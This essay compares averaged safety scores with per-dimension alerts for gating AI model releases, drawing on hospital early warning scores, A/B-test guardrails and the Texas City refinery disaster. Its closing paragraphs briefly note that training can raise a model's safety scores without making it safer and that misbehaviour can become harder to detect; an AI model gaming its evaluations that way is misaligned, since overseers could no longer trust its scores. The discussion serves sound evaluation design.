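*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate for a company's internal marketing assistant. Over four weeks, the gate scored 38 test runs on five dimensions: task success, how well the assistant kept track of the conversation, speed, safety, and evidence coverage, which is the share of answers citing a source among those that needed outside facts. It rejected a version outright if any dimension fell below 70% of its target. This happened twice, both times because evidence coverage was 50% against a target of 80%. Without that dimension, the gate would have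 released both.

An overall score could also have caught the two bad versions. The plain average of the four percentage scores (leaving out speed) was 86.75% in the two rejected runs and at least 95.1% in the other 36, so any cut-off between those figures would have rejected the same two. But if the developer had set the cut-off by averaging the four targets, it would have been 86.25%, and both bad versions would have passed by half a percentage point.

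The two rejected runs were the first two, so there was no earlier version to compare them with. Maiorano also defined a severe failure by the gate's own thresholds, so the gate couldn't miss one. An AI judge that read the responses agreed with the gate only slightly more often than chance. The judge found some poor answers that the gate's checks missed, while the gate caught slow responses and routing errors that the judge couldn't detect from the text.

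An average has hidden a problem in at least one real case. Xu and Wu report that in July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the team had focused on average and median usage before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, and had missed cases where usage was much higher. This was a problem with usage rather than safety, and we can't tell from one example how often averages hide failures.

The closest direct comparison in machine learning concerns dataset shift, where the data a model receives starts to differ from the data it was trained on. *Failing Loudly* (2018) compared many separate tests, combined with a Bonferroni correction, against joint tests of all the variables together. The two approaches performed about equally well, so the correction reduced statistical power less than the researchers had expected. But the joint tests were more sensitive than an average would be, because they can detect a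 change even when rises and falls cancel out in the average.

### The National Early Warning Score

Hospitals have much more experience with this choice. Nurses regularly measure patients' vital signs to notice when someone is deteriorating, and staff can respond either to a total score or to one extreme sign. The best-known total is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), developed by the Royal College of Physicians in the UK. It gives up to three points for each of six signs, depending on how far it is from normal, and two points if the patient is receiving extra oxygen. A total of 5 triggers an urgent review, and 7 triggers an emergency response.

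These two invented patients show the difference between the approaches:

| Sign | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 | 97% | 0 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.5 °C | 1 | 37.0 °C | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 | 1 | 120 | 0 |
| Heart rate | 95 | 1 | 135 | 3 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
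| **Total** | | **6** | | **3** |

A patient who is slightly abnormal on five vital signs can reach the threshold for an urgent review, although no single sign is extreme. Another patient can have a dangerously fast heart rate but a low total score. Many hospitals therefore respond to a total of 5 or to any single sign that scores 3. The US Veterans Health Administration, however, tells its staff that a single score of 3 shouldn't lead to intervention by itself.

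No sign can score below zero in NEWS, so a normal temperature can't make up for a dangerous heart rate. In an average safety score, an improvement on one dimension can cancel out a decline on another, so good results for NEWS are not evidence that an average would work. But a developer could copy the NEWS design by giving each dimension up to three points for a decline and none for an improvement, and adding the points.

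### Adding a single-sign trigger on geriatric wards

Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, followed 511 frail patients, with a median age of 85, in three Belgian hospitals. They tested NEWS and GEWS, a version of NEWS with cut-offs adjusted for frail older people and an extra score for pain. They counted unexpected deaths, transfers to intensive care, unexpected moves to palliative care and urgent treatments as events. Of the 348 events, 91% were urgent treatments. They calculated the scores afterwards, so the scores couldn't influence patients' care.

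| Rule | Alarms | Alarms followed by an event within 12 hours | Share of pre-event observations that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS of at least 5 | 523 | 36.5% | 30.3% |
| NEWS of at least 5, or any sign scoring 3 | 879 | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| GEWS of at least 5 | 459 | 49.7% | 36.2% |
| GEWS of at least 5, or any sign scoring 3 | 773 | 32.3% | 39.7% |

On a 24-bed ward, adding the single-sign trigger to GEWS would catch about one more true event every ten days and raise about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false. For NEWS, the published rates imply about 1.6 more events and 17 more alarms over the same period. The paper reports that only 5 of 297 observations with an extreme sign came before an event. This is hard to reconcile with the alarm counts, but by either figure the great majority of the extra alarms were false.

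A ward willing to accept more alarms could catch more events per added alarm by lowering the threshold for the total score than by adding a single-sign trigger. Lowering the GEWS threshold from 5 to 4, with the single-sign trigger in use both times, added about seven alarms for each extra event caught. Introducing the single-sign trigger added about twice as many alarms per extra event.

Baeyens and colleagues recommend calling the doctor at a GEWS of 5, without the single-sign trigger. They also advise nurses who strongly suspect that a patient is deteriorating to act whatever the score. When one sign is extreme, they recommend measuring all the vital signs again immediately. An AI developer could similarly respond to an alert on one dimension by rerunning the tests before deciding whether to delay a release.

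### A single-sign system that reported better results

Staff at a federal hospital in North Chicago use single warning signs rather than a combined score. They call a team from intensive care if a patient has any one of 14 signs, including a general "condition of concern". Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, reviewed 182 of these calls. Only 10 of the patients had reached a National Early Warning Score (NEWS) of 7, the threshold for an emergency response, and 158 had a score of 4 or less. Yet 122 of the 182 were moved to a higher level of care, 58 of them to intensive care.

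The study by Gazmuri and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that the single-sign system outperformed NEWS. It included only patients whom the system had flagged, so it couldn't count those whom NEWS would have caught and the system missed. The team that answered each call also helped decide whether to move the patient, so a transfer doesn't independently confirm that the call was necessary. And 47% of the signs that triggered the calls have no equivalent in NEWS, so part of the advantage came from monitoring more signs.

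The way the researchers calculated NEWS may have been a bigger problem. They appear to have given points only for the signs that prompted the call. If so, the 137 calls prompted by a single sign could never have reached 7 points, however abnormal the patient's other signs were.

The hospital also reported only three cardiac arrests in 3,554 admissions, or 0.8 per thousand. A survey of 101 veterans' hospitals found rates from 1.4 to 11.8 per thousand. But with so few cases, the 95% interval for the hospital's rate is about 0.2 to 2.5 per thousand, and hospitals differ in how ill their patients are.

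### Both systems in one emergency department

*NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* (Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the direct test by applying both kinds of rule to the same 1,586 emergency patients at Oslo University Hospital. The combined score was NEWS2, an updated version of NEWS. The hospital's own rule required one extreme sign, such as a pulse above 130 or a systolic blood pressure below 90.

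| Rule | Deaths flagged, of 154 | Deaths missed | Survivors flagged, of 1,432 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 above 6 | 112 | 42 | 541 |
| One extreme sign | 79 | 75 | 418 |

The total score flagged 33 more of the patients who died, but also 123 more of those who survived. To compare rules that go off at different rates, the researchers used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a rule ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect rule gives 1.

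After Engebretsen and colleagues excluded patients with orders against resuscitation or intensive care, the AUC for deaths was 0.62 for NEWS2 above 6 and 0.57 for the single-sign rule, a statistically significant difference. The two did not differ significantly in predicting admission to intensive care or the need for critical care in the emergency department. Every cut-off had an AUC below 0.7 on every outcome, which the researchers class as poor.

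The comparison may somewhat favour the single-sign rule on critical care. Staff had used the rule to help choose which patients got a full emergency team, and patients seen by such a team are more likely to receive critical care. Engebretsen and colleagues suggested keeping the single-sign rule and adding a trigger at a NEWS2 score above 4.

### Why the hospital studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from who was in each study and what counted as a failure. The Belgian study included patients whether or not a score flagged them, while the Chicago study included only those the single-sign system had caught. The Belgian study also added single signs to a total score, while the Oslo study compared single signs with a total score. An extra trigger may work tolerably well alone but still not be worth adding on a ward that already uses a total score.

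The thresholds also differed. An oxygen saturation of 91% scores three points in NEWS, but the Oslo rule required a saturation below 85%. With looser limits, the Oslo rule would have caught more deaths and raised more false alarms.

The type of illness also matters. In *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, Torvik, Nymo and colleagues (2025) studied 264 such transfers in Norway and found that 62% of the patients had reached a NEWS of 5 in the previous 24 hours. These included 34 of 41 patients with sepsis and 64 of 75 with respiratory failure, which usually disturb several vital signs, but only 2 of 15 with acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one) and 6 of 19 with internal bleeding.

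A single-sign trigger would not necessarily have caught the rest. Of the 100 patients who never reached 5 points, at least 46 never had a total above 2, so none of their signs can have scored 3. These patients had a problem that neither rule could detect from their vital signs, much like a hidden failure in a model.

Total scores tend to do better than separate alerts when researchers compare them across many hospital patients. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* used data from California and Illinois and found that NEWS, a total score, predicted deaths best of the systems it tested. The others included Between the Flags, an Australian chart on which one sign in a danger zone can prompt a call.

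### Better warnings have not clearly saved lives

Predicting deterioration is useful only if staff can act on it. A 2021 Cochrane review cited by Gazmuri and colleagues concluded that early warning and rapid response systems may make little or no difference to hospital deaths or unplanned admissions to intensive care. According to Torvik and colleagues, other systematic reviews and randomised trials haven't found a clear benefit either, and a 2019 review warned that early warning scores could harm care if they perform worse than staff expect.

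One possible reason is that staff already know the patient is ill. In the Norwegian study, about half of the flagged patients had no clear recent rise in their score, so staff may have learned little from the alarm. Doctors may also arrive too late or have no effective treatment. The finding doesn't favour either type of trigger, but it means that a rule can catch more failures without reducing harm.

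Haegdorens (2023), in *Predicting serious adverse events or a safety net*, argues that hospitals should use NEWS mainly to rule danger out. He writes that a patient who scores below 5 is less likely to have a serious event in the next 24 hours. That is true, but when failures are rare, nearly every all-clear is correct, even with a poor test. On the Belgian wards, a score below 5 added little reassurance, since about 94% of all observations had no event in the following 12 hours, compared with 95.6% of those with a NEWS below 5.

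### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many false alarms start to respond more slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, cited estimates that 85% to 99% of alarms from bedside equipment needed no clinical response. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, 80 of which ended in death. In some incidents staff had wrongly turned alarms off, but others had different causes, such as alarms that nobody could hear.

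Early warning scores also create a lot of work. At the 200-bed Norwegian hospital, 12,212 observations in a year reached a NEWS of 5, or about 33 a day. In a different year, that threshold had identified 164 of the patients who went to intensive care unexpectedly. On the ward for lung disease and cancer, 25% of observations reached 5, compared with 4% on the ward for orthopaedics and ear, nose and throat surgery.

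A small amount of alarm fatigue could cancel the benefit of extra alarms. In the Belgian study, adding the single-sign trigger to GEWS raised the number of events caught by about 10%. If the additional false alarms caused staff to ignore 9% of all alarms, they would act on about as many events as with GEWS alone. The study did not measure staff responses because staff never saw the scores.

Automated monitoring of machine-learning systems may have the same problem. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports that monitoring systems rarely correct for repeated testing and usually keep default thresholds designed for a single test. Whoever receives the alerts then has to work out which ones matter.

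### What guardrail metrics catch in online experiments

Companies that run many A/B tests watch guardrail metrics, which must not get worse while a team tries to improve something else. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) reports that Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month. After review, the company stopped about five of them.

Airbnb used three rules. One flagged an experiment if a metric fell by more than a set percentage. Another required enough data to measure the metric precisely. The third flagged any statistically significant fall, however small, and was intended for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue.

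Some of the 20 experiments that continued each month may have harmed one metric in return for a larger gain elsewhere, a tradeoff Airbnb accepted, so they were not necessarily false alarms. The count covers only flagged experiments, so it doesn't show how many harmful changes went unnoticed or how many an overall measure would have caught. It does show that separate alerts can lead to decisions without stopping most of the experiments they flag.

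Spotify's 42% rollback rate doesn't show how often guardrails caught a regression, because it includes changes that only failed to improve their target. *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (Rydberg, 2026) first attributes the rollbacks to guardrails that detected regressions, but later counts these other changes too. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* confirms that the 42% includes them. Both pages promote software that Spotify sells.

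Spotify's *Beyond Winning* gives a more careful breakdown. In the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments, about 64% of experiments gave enough information for a decision, including about 12% that produced an improvement worth releasing. The other 52% or so found either a regression or no meaningful effect. The article doesn't give the number of regressions, so we can't tell how many bad changes the guardrails stopped.

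*AgentX* (2026) describes a system that uses AI agents to improve product recommendations. When one guardrail metric falls, an agent considers the metrics together and refers any serious concern to a person instead of rejecting the change automatically. The paper reports that this prevents many good changes from being rejected because of noise, while still catching those that do real harm.

### The Texas City refinery

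On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 people. Operators had overfilled a tower while restarting a unit, and flammable liquid escaped and caught fire. The US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report found that BP had relied on its personal injury rate as a measure of safety. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker reached a similar conclusion that year. BP had taken falling injury rates as evidence that its refineries were also controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

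Falls and cuts are common and make up most of the injury rate. Major explosions are very rare, so the rate can improve for years while pipes corrode and operators get used to unsafe start-ups. A separate measure at Texas City, the number of recorded leaks and spills (which the industry calls losses of containment), rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. If the leaks and spills occurred independently, that rise is more than six times the expected random variation, so even an alert with a high threshold would have gone off.

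BP had other warnings. Three workers died in accidents at the refinery in 2004, and a survey in the weeks before the explosion found that many staff feared a catastrophe. An alert on leaks would have helped only if managers had acted on it, and they had not acted effectively on the warnings they already had.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the tower. An alarm for high liquid level went off as the tower filled, but operators routinely filled it past that point when restarting the unit. A second alarm failed. The main level gauge was badly calibrated and showed the level falling while it was rising. A safety score can similarly improve because a model's misbehaviour has become harder to detect.

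The Texas City refinery explosion supports tracking different kinds of danger separately, and the oil industry later adopted standard measures for leaks and other process safety failures. But investigators studied this refinery because it exploded. Other refineries may have had similar increases in leaks without a disaster, so one accident can't show how many false alarms a rule based on leaks would produce.

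### What carries over to AI evaluation

A developer could adapt the hospital studies' method by going back over its past releases and calculating which ones each rule would have flagged, as Baeyens and colleagues did with patients' records. People who hadn't seen the scores would decide from incident reports and user complaints which releases had got worse. They would also need to examine the releases that neither rule flagged, which the Chicago study couldn't do. The developer could then calculate how many extra alarms separate alerts raise for each extra failure they catch.

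The point values in NEWS can't be applied directly to AI safety. NEWS uses seven measurements, and researchers have repeatedly checked its totals against deaths, cardiac arrests and intensive-care admissions. AI developers may track several dozen dimensions, and they have little evidence on how much harm follows from a five-point fall on any of them. Without that evidence, they have no good way to decide whether such a fall should score one point or three.

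Hospitals also learn much faster which alarms were right. The Norwegian hospital recorded 11,310 admissions in a year, and usually knew within days whether a patient had needed intensive care. AI developers have far fewer releases to learn from. If a release gave some users worse advice about self-harm, the company might never find out what happened to those users.

Vital signs are also harder to improve without improving the patient's health than safety scores are to raise without making a model safer. A drug can bring down a fever without treating the infection, but doctors know to look for this. Training can raise a model's scores without making it safer, so a score that predicted harm in one generation of models may not predict it in the next. A developer would have to keep checking its scores against real incidents, including after releases that raised no alert.
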